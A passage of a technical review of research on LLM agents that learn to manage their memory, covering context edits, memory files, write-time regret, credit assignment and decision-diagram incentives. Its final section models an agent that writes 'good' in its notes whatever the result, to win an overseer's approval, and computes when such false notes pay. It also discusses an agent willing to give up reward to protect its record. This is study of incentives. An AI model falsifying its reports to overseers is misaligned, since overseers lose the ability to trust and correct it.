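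Wang and colleagues also left out tests in which new information contradicts old, because they considered the existing ones unrealistic. Their results therefore don't show whether the agent can do what Memory-R1's manager did with Buddy and Scout.

### Removing records from the context

Zhang and colleagues give every record in the context a number. The agent can use an ordinary tool, such as a web search, or it can edit its memory by listing the records to remove and writing a note:

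new context = old context − listed records + note

For example, an agent that has answered the first of eight questions can remove the pages it read and keep only a note of the answer. The note is itself a numbered record, so the agent can remove or replace it later.

Editing the context complicates training because the model generated its earlier text with the removed records still in context, so training can't use the final context for the whole attempt. Zhang and colleagues split each attempt at every edit, so that an attempt with two edits gives three pieces, and train on each piece separately with the context the model had when generating it.

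The reward is 1 if the agent completes the task, −0.1 if it exceeds 20,000 tokens of context or 40 steps, and 0 otherwise. Every part of an attempt gets the same credit, so if an agent deletes something useful and succeeds anyway, training reinforces the deletion. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may delete information it will need later.

Reward alone wasn't enough to get training started. In early experiments, even OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 didn't use the memory tool, used it repeatedly to no effect, or lost track of the task after editing their memory. Zhang and colleagues therefore had DeepSeek-V3.1 produce examples, with reminders to edit its memory as the context grew. They removed the reminders and trained their models to imitate the successful examples before using reinforcement learning.

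Training sessions had at most three questions, while test sessions had up to eight. All the systems in this table started from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5:

| Method | Two questions | Eight questions | Tokens processed per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without memory edits | 62.5% | 39.3% | 193,000 |
| Imitation only | 65.2% | 49.3% | 94,000 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 54.3% | 82,000 |
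| Edits every five steps | 67.2% | 51.6% | 70,000 |

Memory edits matter far more in long sessions than in short ones. On single questions, the agent scored about the same on average with edits (53.7%) as without them (53.5%). In sessions of eight questions, the agent with edits beat Qwen3-235B, a model almost 17 times as large, which kept its full history and answered 48.9% correctly.

The case for letting the agent choose when to edit its memory is weaker. Editing on a fixed schedule came within 3 percentage points of letting the agent choose in the longest sessions, did slightly better in the shortest, and used fewer tokens. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from editing at all and from what the agent writes.

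The learned habits also depended on the model. In sessions with eight questions, reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average number of edits from 2.8 to 3.7. This model usually removed about six records at a time. The larger model hardly changed how often it edited. It tended to remove about two records while researching a question and about six after finishing one.

### Special memory tools or ordinary files

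AgeMem, by Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), uses one policy to manage both long-term and short-term memory. The agent has six tools for storing, revising, removing and retrieving long-term entries, and for summarizing or filtering its current context. The original training has three stages and combines several rewards.

Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, doubted that special tools were a good choice, because a language model's training data includes many file commands but none of AgeMem's tools. They therefore gave their agent only a command line and a folder that lasts for the whole task. When the context is nearly full, the software prompts the agent to save its progress in a file of at most 8,192 bytes, then clears the context and leaves only the file's location. The agent has to open the file to recover what it saved. It can also keep other notes in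 the folder.

Qwen3.5-4B was trained on four kinds of task: a series of six related purchases, software repair, answering questions from a collection of documents, and building machine-learning models. The only reward came from the task. The table shows success rates on 512 test tasks.

| Memory | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Files, without training | 17.4% |
| AgeMem's tools, trained on the same rewards | 25.3% |
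| AgeMem's tools, with the original training method | 38.7% |
| CompactionRL, which learns to summarize its context | 48.0% |
| Files, trained | 54.4% |

When Luo and colleagues trained AgeMem's tools on task reward alone, the agent tried to use them in only 53 of 261,941 responses, and 49 of these attempts were malformed and one worked. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what an agent sometimes does, so the tools never became useful. With the original training method, the agent stored a fact, retrieved it and used it in 14.1% of tasks. The agent with files did so in 20.9% of tasks late in training, not counting the progress file that the software required.

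Other tests show that the agent with files relied on what it wrote. When Luo and colleagues stopped it just after its first context was cleared and emptied its files, its success rate fell by 14.1 percentage points. When they put in notes from a different task of the same kind instead, the rate fell by 11.5 points. In another experiment, they left the agent's memory writes out of the training updates, and the trained agent succeeded in only 21.1% of tasks.

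### Learning what to write from a teacher

Their second paper, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II*, replaces task reward with a teacher. The small model, or student, does the task itself. A larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, then scores every token the student wrote:

signal = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the signal is +1.10, and the student becomes more likely to write it. If the teacher gives it 0.02, the signal is −2.30. The student therefore gets feedback on each word of a note instead of waiting for the outcome of the whole task.

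Luo and colleagues tested this on five kinds of task, dropping the document questions and adding office work and website design. The average score was 45.3 for the untrained 4-billion-parameter student, 54.2 after training on task reward and 64.6 after training with the teacher. The teacher scored 76.0. But in website design, the student trained on task reward scored 46.5, while the teacher and the student it trained both scored about 40. Training on task reward can therefore produce a student that outperforms the teacher, even though the teacher gives more detailed feedback.

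When Luo and colleagues left out the feedback on tokens in memory files, most of the improvement disappeared. When they instead left out feedback on the same number of randomly chosen tokens, the score fell only to 63.3.

They also followed the trained agent through 65 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, which was outside its training data. The agent read back 329 of its 337 notes after exactly one context replacement and never read back three others. The table compares the trained agent with the same model before training.

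| Per task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Times it wrote the progress file | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| Times it read the file | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| Writes at least one step before a replacement | 6.5% | 13.2% |

The software prompts the agent to write a note before every context replacement and then gives it the note's location, which partly explains the high rate of reading back. An agent that works longer on a task also goes through more contexts and has to write more notes, which raises its note count.

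A further test is better evidence that the agent had learned to save its progress. When the software cleared the context whether or not the agent had written a note, the trained agent's average score on the five kinds of task fell only from 64.6 to 62.6.

The two papers also report different gains from training on task reward. Training raised the average from 17.4 to 54.4 in the first paper, but raised a different average only from 45.3 to 54.2 in the second, which used half as many training updates. The second gain was smaller mainly because the untrained model did much better, especially at shopping, where its success rate was 77.3%, up from 11.6% in the first paper. Luo and colleagues had revised the rewards and the tool format between the papers. Rewards can't affect an untrained model, so the new format probably explains much of the increase. That is a reason for designers to try improving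 the tools and instructions before training the write rule.

### What the agent can recover after a bad write

Suppose a shopping agent helps a customer buy a black phone case and has to remember the color for a later purchase, but writes down "gray".

If the memory is a fixed-size text, the agent loses the original at once, and each later rewrite copies the error. In a memory bank, the error stays in one entry, and another entry may still mention the black case. But updating or deleting an entry destroys the old version unless the software keeps a copy.

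An agent that edits its context can see the original record until it removes that record. Zhang and colleagues point out that after that, the agent can't recover any detail its note left out.

Files give the agent the most options. It can write a new file instead of changing the old one, or save the product page next to its own summary. Letta Code, an agent framework that Luo and colleagues tested, keeps its memory files in git, which preserves earlier versions. None of this helps with information that the agent never saved. In software repair, the agent can often get that information again by rerunning a test, but a customer may not be willing to repeat an answer.

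### What each design costs per step

A fixed-size text keeps the context short, but the agent has to write a new memory at every step. With a bank, the agent has to run a search for each new piece of information and decide what, if anything, to change. The agent reads only the entries that the search returns, so the bank can grow far beyond the context window.

Context edits are less frequent. Zhang and colleagues' larger agent made about four in an eight-question session, and its context averaged 3,500 tokens. Because the context stayed the same between edits, the software could reuse more of its earlier computation. Their 7-billion-parameter agent finished its tasks in 40% less time than a similar agent without memory edits, although it used its tools more often.

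When an agent keeps its memory in files, each read or write normally takes one of its limited actions. In the software repair tasks in Luo and colleagues' first paper, the agent was allowed 40 actions and the context was cleared about 0.9 times per task, so the progress file used about two actions. In a series of six purchases, the context was cleared about five times, so the file used about ten actions.

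### Transfer to new tasks

Each team reports some success outside its training data, though all the tests are fairly close to the training tasks. Memory-R1 improved answers on two other sets of conversations, and Mem-α handled inputs more than ten times as long as any in training. Zhang and colleagues' agent handled more questions per session than it was trained on.

Luo and colleagues tested their agent further from its training data than the other studies did. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, training with files and task reward raised the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate from 7.6% to 15.8%. On Terminal-Bench, training with the teacher raised its success rate from 23.1% to 30.0%. But the training tasks also included programming, and the agent cleared its context less than once per problem on SWE-bench Verified, so we can't tell from a comparison with untrained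 models how much of the improvement came from better memory and how much from better programming.

Almost all the evidence comes from teams testing their own systems. This table gives each system's average score and the most informative comparison in the same test. The tests differ, so scores in different rows aren't comparable.

| System | Score | Comparison | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
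| MEM1 | 39.5 | 59.1 for Memory as Action | A rival team |
| Memory-R1 | 62.7 | 58.8 for imitating GPT-5 | Its own team |
| Mem-α | 59.2 | 50.2 for searching the original text | Its own team, in a preprint |
| Memory as Action | 59.1 | 58.2 for edits on a fixed schedule | Its own team |
| AgeMem | 38.7 | 54.4 for files | A rival team, in a preprint |
| Files, task reward | 54.4 | 48.0 for learned summaries | Its own team, in a preprint |
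| Files, teacher | 64.6 | 54.2 for task reward | Its own team, in a preprint |

Luo and colleagues cite MEM1, Memory-R1, Memory as Action and AgeMem as conference publications. The results for Mem-α and both file-based agents come only from their authors' own preprints.

### Memory in deployed agents

Developers can add memory to an agent without training its model. Mem0 extracts facts from conversations and maintains them in a bank. MemGPT, from which Letta Code descends, moves text between the context and outside storage, much as an operating system moves data between memory and disk. Other frameworks link notes together or arrange a conversation's facts by time. All of them rely on instructions to get the model to store the right things. As Wang and colleagues note, this approach also works with commercial models whose weights developers can't change.

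A memory framework adds little if the model uses it badly. In Luo and colleagues' first paper, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model succeeded in 19.7% of tasks with Mem0, 17.8% with Letta Code and 17.4% with plain files. Differences this small could be due to chance.

However, a more capable model may not need special training. The teacher model in the second paper was not trained specifically to use this memory, yet it used the same files and outscored every student. A developer with access to a strong model may gain more from giving it clear instructions and a folder for notes than from training a smaller model to manage its memory.

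## How to judge and train single memory writes

When an agent that manages its own memory fails a task, its memory may have been too small, or the agent may have stored the wrong things. The first problem calls for a larger memory and the second for a better write rule, but the success rate alone doesn't show which problem occurred. The preprint *Decision-Sufficient State Representations* (Shen and Li, 2026) separates the two for a language-model agent whose writer rewrites one short text at every step, as in MEM1. The reader sees only that text and the current observation.

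### Budget loss and write-time regret

Let L be the reader's loss at one decision, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right action. Shen and Li measure L with three different inputs: the full history, the text the writer actually wrote, and a "hindsight" text of the same maximum size. To get the hindsight text, a model compresses the whole history in one go, eight times, and they keep the version that gives the lowest loss at that decision. Then:

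budget loss = L(hindsight text) − L(full history)

write-time regret = L(written text) − L(hindsight text)

The budget loss and the regret add up to the total loss from using the written text instead of the full history. Suppose the reader gives the right action a probability of 0.9 with the full history, 0.8 with the hindsight text and 0.25 with the written text. The budget loss is ln(0.9/0.8), or 0.12, and the regret is ln(0.8/0.25), or 1.16, so most of the loss comes from what the writer chose to keep.

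The hindsight text is only the best of one model's eight attempts, so it is a reference point, not a bound. If another text of the same size does better, the regret is negative. The budget loss is therefore less strict than Kutay and colleagues' D(B), which compares full recall with the best possible use of the memory. The hindsight text also has to serve only one decision, while a real memory has to serve every later one, so some of the regret may be unavoidable for any writer that can't see the future.

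### What the cooking games showed

Shen and Li used text-based cooking games with 6 to 12 rooms. A scripted explorer first visits every room, opens every container, and reads a three-ingredient recipe in the kitchen. The reader then takes over and has to find, cut and cook the ingredients. One wrong cut or cooking method loses the game. The writer and the reader were both versions of a 4-billion-parameter model, and the reader stayed fixed after its own training.

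The table shows the percentage of 45 validation games that the reader won with at most 128 tokens of memory. In the last three columns, the agent wandered between rooms after reading the recipe.

| What the reader sees | No walk | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| The game's true facts | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97.8 |
| Free summary | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 |
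| List of beliefs, each marked with how certain it is | 8.9 | 6.7 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| Three fixed slots | 11.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Summary with a rule about what to keep | 11.1 | 11.1 | 2.2 | 6.7 |

The last four rows come from an untrained writer with different prompts. Their budget loss was close to zero, while their regret ranged from about 0.5 to 1.7. Shen and Li conclude that the writer's choices are the bottleneck, not the size of the memory.

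That conclusion needs some qualification, because a real writer has to store more than the text with the true facts does. That text averages only 47 tokens because software rebuilds it at every step and lists only what the agent still needs, including the route to the next useful room. A real writer explores before it knows the recipe, so it has to keep the locations of many foods that may not matter. A larger memory also helped. With 256 tokens and no walk, the free summary won 20% of games and the summary with a rule won 40%. So 128 tokens are enough for a writer that knows what to write, but extra room reduces the harm from a poor writer's choices.

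### Creating a real delay

Shen and Li first tested whether regret grows with delay by adding a random walk of up to 40 steps between the exploration and the recipe. The walk had no consistent effect on regret, which fell slightly with two of the prompts they compared and rose slightly with a third.

There were two reasons. Each time the agent entered a room, the game described its contents again, so the walk showed the writer again where things were. And at 87% of the decisions checked, the most important observation was the recipe, which the agent read after the walk.

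They then moved the walk to after the recipe. In a pilot with the free summary, regret was 0.69 without a walk, 0.45 with a 40-step walk before the recipe, and 1.76 with the same walk after it. Regret with the later walk fell to 1.13 when the game hid the room descriptions during it. This suggests that much of the harm came from new text crowding out the recipe, not just from the number of rewrites.

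The walk also changes where the agent starts to cook. Without a walk, it always starts in the kitchen, but after a 40-step walk it starts there in only 17 of the 45 games, and games where it starts elsewhere take about twice as many steps. But the reader with the full history won just as often after a walk, so the delay still mainly affects agents that depend on the written text.

In one game, the recipe said to chop and roast a red bell pepper, a carrot and a banana. The summary written when the agent read the recipe included all of this. Forty steps later, the summary described a driveway and some exits, and mentioned the cookbook only as something the agent still had to reach. The agent eventually cooked the carrot on the stove, which fries it instead of roasting it, and lost.

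### Scoring a memory after later rewrites

To train the writer, Shen and Li needed to score several candidate texts for the same step. One way is to keep the candidate unchanged, add the raw observations that follow it, and measure how well the reader makes the next decisions. But in actual use the reader never sees the candidate in that form. If a candidate contains the recipe but the writer will drop the recipe two steps later, this method still scores the candidate as if the recipe were available for every later decision.

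They therefore also tried a score for which the writer rewrites the candidate at each later step and the reader sees only the result. To compare the two scores, they took 200 points in the games, wrote eight candidates at each, and played all 1,600 continuations to the end.

The score based on unchanged candidates correlated with the final outcome at 0.07 at most. The carried-forward score correlated at 0.48 when it covered up to 12 later decisions, but at only 0.05 when it covered one. With a delay after the recipe, the correlation fell to 0.26, partly because all eight candidates led to the same result at 91 of the 200 points.

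### Gains at short delays and failure at long ones

The training method first teaches the writer to imitate the best-scoring candidates, then to prefer the best candidate at each step over the worst. Shen and Li tested it once on 90 new games, after fixing all their choices. The table gives the percentage of games won with 128 tokens.

| Writer | No walk | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
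| Free summary, untrained | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Free summary, trained | 10.4 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| List of beliefs, untrained | 11.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Summary with a rule, untrained | 14.4 | 6.7 | 0 | 2.2 |

Without a walk, training added 7.0 percentage points to the win rate, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 12.2. The trained win rate is the average of three training runs, which won 3.3%, 15.6% and 12.2%, so one run gained nothing. The interval reflects variation between games but not between training runs, so the gain is less certain than the interval suggests. A different prompt achieved about as much as training.

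The trained writer missed its targets at long delays. Before the experiment, Shen and Li had aimed for it to beat the best untrained prompt by 8 points across the 20-step and 40-step walks. It won by 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. They had also aimed to cut regret by 40% at these delays, but regret fell by only 2%.

They trace the failure to credit assignment. In about half of the training examples, none of the candidates written after the agent had read the recipe contained any of the recipe's instructions, because an earlier rewrite had already dropped them. When the candidates did differ, the more complete one scored higher no more often than the less complete one.

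If each rewrite keeps the recipe with probability 0.9, the recipe has only a 1.5% chance of surviving 40 more rewrites, so keeping it now makes almost no difference to the outcome. If each later rewrite kept it with probability 0.99, the chance would be 67%, and keeping it now would matter a lot. As in the corridor trap, several choices have to change together, but here they are all writes.

Training only on examples where some of the recipe survived gave the best writer overall, but it didn't reduce regret at long delays. A handwritten rule avoids the problem because it applies to every rewrite at once. Under this rule, the writer had to keep the locations of food, tools and appliances, which doors and containers were open, and how the rooms connect. At every delay, the rule gave lower regret than training did, but it led to no wins after the 20-step walk and relied on knowledge of the task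 that the trained writer didn't have.

### Comparing each memory with the one before

A memory may be useful because of earlier writes, so *Learning What to Remember* (Tang, Liu and Sarabi, 2026) isolates what the latest rewrite added. The writer reads a document in 1,024-token chunks and rewrites a memory of at most 256 tokens after each chunk. A fixed reader uses the memory and the current chunk to extract facts, such as which method a scientific paper tested on which dataset.

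Let F(t, j) be the reader's score on chunk j when it uses the memory written after chunk t. Training works as follows:

1. The writer goes through the whole document, and the software saves every version of the memory.
2. The reader extracts facts from each chunk several times, using the current memory, each earlier one and an empty one.
3. The gain from rewrite t is the sum of F(t, j) − F(t − 1, j) over the current chunk and all later ones.
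4. The credit for rewrite t is its own gain plus the gains of all later rewrites.
5. The algorithm compares this credit with the usual credit at that position in a document, and makes rewrites with above-average credit more likely.

Suppose a paper has three chunks. The first names a dataset, and the reader needs the name to understand the third. The reader scores 0.2 on every chunk without the name and 0.6 on the third chunk with it. If the writer stores the name at once and keeps it, the rewards from each step onward add up to 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. A standard learner would credit the three rewrites with these totals, although the second and third changed nothing. The new method gives credits of 0.4, 0 and 0.

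The difference between the two kinds of credit is the old memory's score on the remaining chunks. The writer can't change that score, because the old memory exists before the rewrite. Tang and colleagues prove that subtracting the score leaves the average direction of the updates the same and changes only their noise. The score works like the baseline that Zaremba and Sutskever subtracted from their rewards. With an untrained writer, subtracting it reduced the variance of the updates by about 25%.

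An earlier method, *HiMPO* (2026), also compares the memory before and after a write. Tang and colleagues retrained it and MemAgent, which learns from the final result, on the same scientific papers. Every system in this table uses the same 14-billion-parameter reader. The scores run from 0 to 100 and combine how accurate the extracted facts are with how many of the correct facts the reader found.

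| Writer | Average memory, in tokens | Groups of names for the same thing | Relations between things |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0 | 40.0 | 18.0 |
| Untrained | 202 | 37.8 | 15.5 |
| HiMPO | 256 | 37.7 | 15.0 |
| MemAgent | 64 | 50.9 | 24.9 |
| Tang and colleagues' method | 43 | 51.3 | 26.5 |

The untrained memory gave worse results than no memory. Training raised both scores and cut the memory by almost 80%, so the writer learned to leave things out. After the first chunk of one paper, the writer recorded that the authors had tested a method called OHEM on the PASCAL VOC 2007 dataset. Three chunks later, the reader correctly linked OHEM to the dataset. Without the memory, the reader linked OHEM to Caffe, the software the authors had used.

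The lead over MemAgent is small compared with the variation between evaluation runs. A comparison with a version trained on the same labels, but with the standard totals as credit, is better evidence for the method. Of the two, only the full method consistently beat having no memory. Both versions learn in the same direction on average, so the improvement probably comes from less noisy updates.

The method needs correct answers for individual chunks and many extra readings during training. A seven-chunk document can require 35 extra readings, although Tang and colleagues reduce the number by skipping chunks that have no labeled answers.

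### Rewarding new information

*CMI-Mem* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward that scores each write before the later questions are known. This is meant to preserve facts that the training questions don't cover, which Memory-R1's reward doesn't account for. The added reward estimates conditional mutual information, which here means how much a new memory entry reveals about the current conversation beyond what the existing memory already reveals.

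They estimate it in four steps:

1. A separate model turns the conversation, the new entry and some existing entries into vectors, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors.
2. The software removes the part of the conversation's vector that the existing entries can explain, and does the same for the new entry's vector.
3. It measures the cosine of the angle between what remains of the two vectors. The result is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated, and negative values count as 0.
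4. If the new entry replaces an old one, it subtracts the old entry's score.

The third step measures the direction of the new content, not its amount. An entry that mostly repeats the existing memory can score as high as an entirely new one if its small new part points in the right direction.

The score is then converted into a reward by a bell curve that peaks at 0.35, which favors moderate novelty. A score of 0.35 gives a reward of 1, 0.5 gives 0.61, and 0.8 gives only 0.01, less than the 0.07 for an entry with no new information. This novelty reward makes up 30% of the main reward, and the other 70% depends on whether a larger model can answer questions from the memory.

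Wang and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters and tested it on 400 questions about long conversation histories:

| Training reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 53.25% |
| New information only | 45.0% |
| Questions only | 56.5% |
| Both | 67.0% |
| Both, with links from memory entries to the original conversation | 68.5% |

The information reward helped a great deal alongside the questions but made the model worse when used alone. It rewards new information, which isn't necessarily useful, and gives the writer no signal about which facts will matter. The links to the original conversation added 1.5 points, which is within the sampling error for 400 questions. Much larger untrained models, prompted to use the same kind of memory, answered about 83% of the questions correctly.

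### Whether either method solves the long-delay problem

The three-chunk example shows what the counterfactual method can't change. The table gives the credit each rewrite gets when the first stores the dataset's name and a later one may drop it.

| What happens to the name | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Third rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both later rewrites keep it | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| The second drops it | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
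| The second keeps it and the third drops it | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

If the third rewrite is going to drop the name, the second gets −0.4 whether or not it keeps the name, so the score doesn't encourage keeping it. The same is true for the writer in the cooking games. Tang and colleagues' proof implies that this holds in general, because their method has the same average effect as the standard totals. Reducing noise can make a weak learning signal easier to detect, but it can't create one where keeping a fact makes no difference.

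Their experiments don't settle how much that helps. The scientific papers average about seven rewrites, and the gain in the cooking games had mostly disappeared by ten rewrites. On privacy policies, a harder test that averages 15 rewrites, the trained writer scored only 0.8 and 1.6 points higher than the untrained one, and Tang and colleagues don't report how far apart the relevant facts were. They also tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, or about 32 rewrites, but there they gave the writer the question before it started reading, so it could use the question to select what to keep.

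CMI-Mem gives its information reward immediately, so later writes don't affect it. But this reward doesn't encourage keeping old facts. Suppose the memory contains a user's allergy and today's conversation is about shoes. Replacing the allergy entry with one about shoes raises the information score, because the software compares both entries with today's conversation. Only the reward for answering questions can discourage that replacement.

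CMI-Mem also avoids the conditions that caused the failure, because it keeps a bank of entries instead of rewriting one text, and the full system can retrieve the original conversation when it answers. A designer who has room to store the original record should probably keep it available for retrieval too.

For agents that can't keep the record, Shen and Li suggest scoring each candidate as if later rewrites will preserve its contents, or starting with short delays and lengthening them as the writer improves. Either method could get several writes to change together, but Shen and Li haven't tested them.

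### Memory as decisions under uncertainty

*Beyond Heuristics* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a general framework for such choices. At each step, the agent observes a state that includes the current message and its available memory. It decides what to read, then what to add or delete. An update counts as a deletion followed by an addition. New information arrives only after the agent has decided. The objective, as in a POMDP, is the expected discounted total reward, which can include penalties for effects such as memory growth.

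Separate rules propose additions and deletions. Each proposal comes with an estimate of its long-term value and a measure of the agent's uncertainty about it. An arbiter then decides which proposals to carry out. Sun and colleagues don't specify the arbiter's rule, but it could, for example, subtract the uncertainty from the value. Suppose deleting an old allergy entry has an estimated value of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.5, while adding a shoe size has a value of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.05. The arbiter would add the shoe size and keep the allergy entry. This caution makes sense because a deletion may be irreversible.

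The paper reports no experiments and lists credit assignment as an open problem. In a later paper, *Hindsight Memory-PRM*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate the value of individual memory operations, and deleted entries to check which ones an answer needed. Their system reached 79.0% on LongMemEval, which CMI-Mem also used. This supports the idea of learning such values but doesn't test the whole framework. Sun and colleagues also call for checking directly whether estimated values predict later results, and the comparison of candidate scores in the cooking games comes close to that test.

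Accurate values wouldn't be enough, however, because the framework defines the value of a write by what happens if the agent continues with its current rules. If a writer usually loses the recipe within ten steps, a perfect estimate would show that storing it now is worth almost nothing. Uncertainty estimates might help by making the agent less likely to drop things, but Shen and Li's method, the counterfactual method and CMI-Mem don't use them. Their experiments leave open whether an arbiter that weighs value against uncertainty would do better than a simple rule about what to keep.

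## What an agent gains by keeping, protecting or falsifying its own record

The methods for judging single writes treat a memory as good if it helps the agent's later decisions. An agent may also gain from its record in other ways, such as when someone else reads it and rewards the agent for what it contains. A modeler who has drawn a memory node can work out both kinds of gain before the agent runs.

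### The incentive to remember

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines incentives by changing one part of a decision diagram and solving it again. It calls an observation material if the agent's best expected utility falls when the modeler deletes the arrow from the observation to the decision. By the same test, an agent has an incentive to remember a fact if its best expected utility is higher when a later decision can depend on that fact. The size of the incentive is the value of memory, which is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the signal in the corridor task.

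Their proofs cover only diagrams with one decision, while remembering takes at least two, one to write and one to act. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) allows several decisions, provided the diagram is soluble, meaning that the agent can find its best rule for each decision without knowing which rules it followed earlier. The modeler uses Lauritzen and Nilsson's test to delete nonrequisite arrows one by one. If an arrow from a chance node to a decision remains at the end, the information it carries is valuable for some choice of probabilities and utilities.

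The result doesn't cover an agent's memory of its own decisions. Suppose an agent picks one of two doors today and again tomorrow, and earns a reward if the choices match. The arrow from today's choice to tomorrow's passes the test, but remembering is worth nothing, because the agent can plan to pick the left door both times.

A memory write can be valuable even though it is also one of the agent's own decisions. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) describes a problem with the same structure as the corridor task, with a coin toss in place of the signal and the agent's first decision in place of the bit. Seeing that decision later is again worth 0.5, because it carries an observation that the agent would otherwise lose. Seeing the choice of door gives the agent nothing it couldn't have planned.

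The coin problem isn't soluble, because a first decision of 1 could stand for heads or tails, depending on the rule that produced it. The complete test therefore doesn't apply, and the modeler may have to solve the diagram to find out whether the memory has any value.

### The incentive to control the record

Everitt and colleagues also define an instrumental control incentive, which an agent has when changing a variable is a means to utility. The modeler changes only a decision's effect on that variable, holds its other effects fixed, and checks whether expected utility changes. For a memory node, the modeler asks whether the agent's expected utility would change if its memory held what a different write would have put there, with the actual write's other effects unchanged.

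This definition also assumes a single decision, so the modeler has to fix the later action rule and treat it as part of the world. Suppose the agent in the corridor turns right when the bit is 1. After a right signal, changing the bit from 1 to 0 would lower the reward from 1 to 0, so the agent has an incentive to control the bit. If the agent ignored the bit at the junction, it would have no incentive to control it.

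A control incentive is possible only if the graph has a path of arrows from the write through the memory to a payoff. Every useful memory node that the agent writes has such a path, so a control incentive alone is not a sign of dishonesty. The corridor agent, for example, controls its bit by recording the truth. Everitt and colleagues caution that a graph can't show how strong one incentive is relative to another. That relative strength determines whether the agent writes a true record or a false one.

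A control incentive differs from value of control, which a variable has if the agent would gain from being able to choose its value. A log that the agent can read but not change may have value of control, but the agent has no control incentive over it because none of the agent's actions affect the log.

An agent can also have a reason to protect its record. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) points out that an agent may lose utility if it can no longer control a variable. In the ten-step corridor where each step flips the bit with probability 0.1, the best score is about 0.55. Preventing every flip would raise the score to 1, so the agent should be willing to give up as much as about 0.45 of reward to do so.

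### Adding the decision rules to the diagram

An ordinary diagram shows what each decision depends on. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) adds a node for the rule behind each decision and one for the probabilities behind each other variable. An arrow from one rule node to another means that the best choice of the second rule can depend on the first, which an ordinary diagram does not show.

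In the corridor, the best write rule and the best action rule depend on each other, so the arrows between them form a loop. If the agent could still see the signal at the junction, the best turn would not depend on the write rule. That would remove one arrow, and the modeler could solve for the action rule first.

*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) uses the rule nodes to distinguish ordinary forgetting from absentmindedness, in which an agent can't tell whether it has already made a decision. The ordinary diagram doesn't show this difference.

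*Discovering Agents* (2022) identifies decisions from the arrows into their rule nodes. By this test, a thermometer's log isn't a decision, because the thermometer would record the same temperatures whatever anyone did with them. An agent's notes are a decision if the agent would change its rule for writing them when their consequences for it changed.

### Why free memory can't hurt

A single agent with fixed preferences, free storage and optimal use of what it stores never loses by having more memory. The proof takes one step. For every policy available without the memory, there is a policy with the memory that acts the same way and ignores what is stored. The larger set of policies contains an equivalent of everything in the smaller one, so its best member is at least as good:

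V*(with memory) ≥ V*(without memory)

Everitt and colleagues use the same step, enlarging the set of policies, in a proof about the value of control. The pig breeder's results are consistent with this, since the breeder earns at least as much with any combination of records as with none.

The argument uses each of its conditions:

- **One agent.** Nobody else changes their behavior because the agent has a memory. If someone did, ignoring the memory would no longer bring back the old result.
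- **Fixed preferences.** The agent's earlier and later selves want the same things, and it doesn't mind what it remembers. Otherwise, a memory could change what the agent wants or make it worse off directly.
- **Free storage.** Writing and keeping the record require no money, time or space that the agent could use for something else.
- **Optimal use.** The agent finds the best policy for the larger memory, including the policy of ignoring it.

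Less memory can be better only if at least one of these conditions fails. Language models often violate the last one. For example, a longer history made Zhang and colleagues' untrained model less accurate.

The guarantee holds even if the memory is corrupted, provided the agent knows how unreliable it is. Suppose a one-step corridor flips the bit with probability 0.7. An agent that trusts the bit scores 0.3, one that ignores it scores 0.5, and one that turns the opposite way from what the bit indicates scores 0.7.

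### A note with two readers

People other than the agent often read its notes. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an agent whose memory files come with instructions to write for its future self. The researchers also value these files because people can inspect and edit them. If those people reward good news, the note that benefits the agent most may no longer be the most accurate one.

Suppose an agent finishes a piece of work and checks the result, which is bad with probability 0.3. It then writes a note, either "good" or "bad". Its later self sees only the note and must choose whether to build on the work or redo it. The correct choice, worth v, is to build on a good result and redo a bad one. An overseer also reads the note and gives approval, worth 1, whenever the note is "good".

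An agent that writes honest notes gets approval, worth 1, 70% of the time and always takes the correct step, worth v, so its expected reward is 0.7 + v. If it always writes "good", it always gets approval, but its later self learns nothing from the notes. The later self does best by building on the work every time, which is correct 70% of the time, so the expected reward is 1 + 0.7v. The expected reward from honest notes is 0.3 × (v − 1) higher, so they are the better choice only if v exceeds 1.

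| Value of a correct next step | Honest notes | Notes that always say "good" | Value of letting the next step depend on the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.35 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 0.3 |

In every row, the agent has an incentive to control the note, because changing it would change what the agent earns. The last row is the only one where it also has an incentive to remember. In the first row, the agent writes entirely for the overseer and would lose nothing if its later self couldn't read the note.

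Lying only some of the time doesn't help. If the agent writes "good" after a fraction q of bad results, it earns 0.7 + v + 0.3q × (1 − v), which is highest at q = 0 or q = 1 unless v is exactly 1, when every q earns the same. False notes leave the later self uninformed rather than deceived, because an agent that follows its best policy knows its own write rule.

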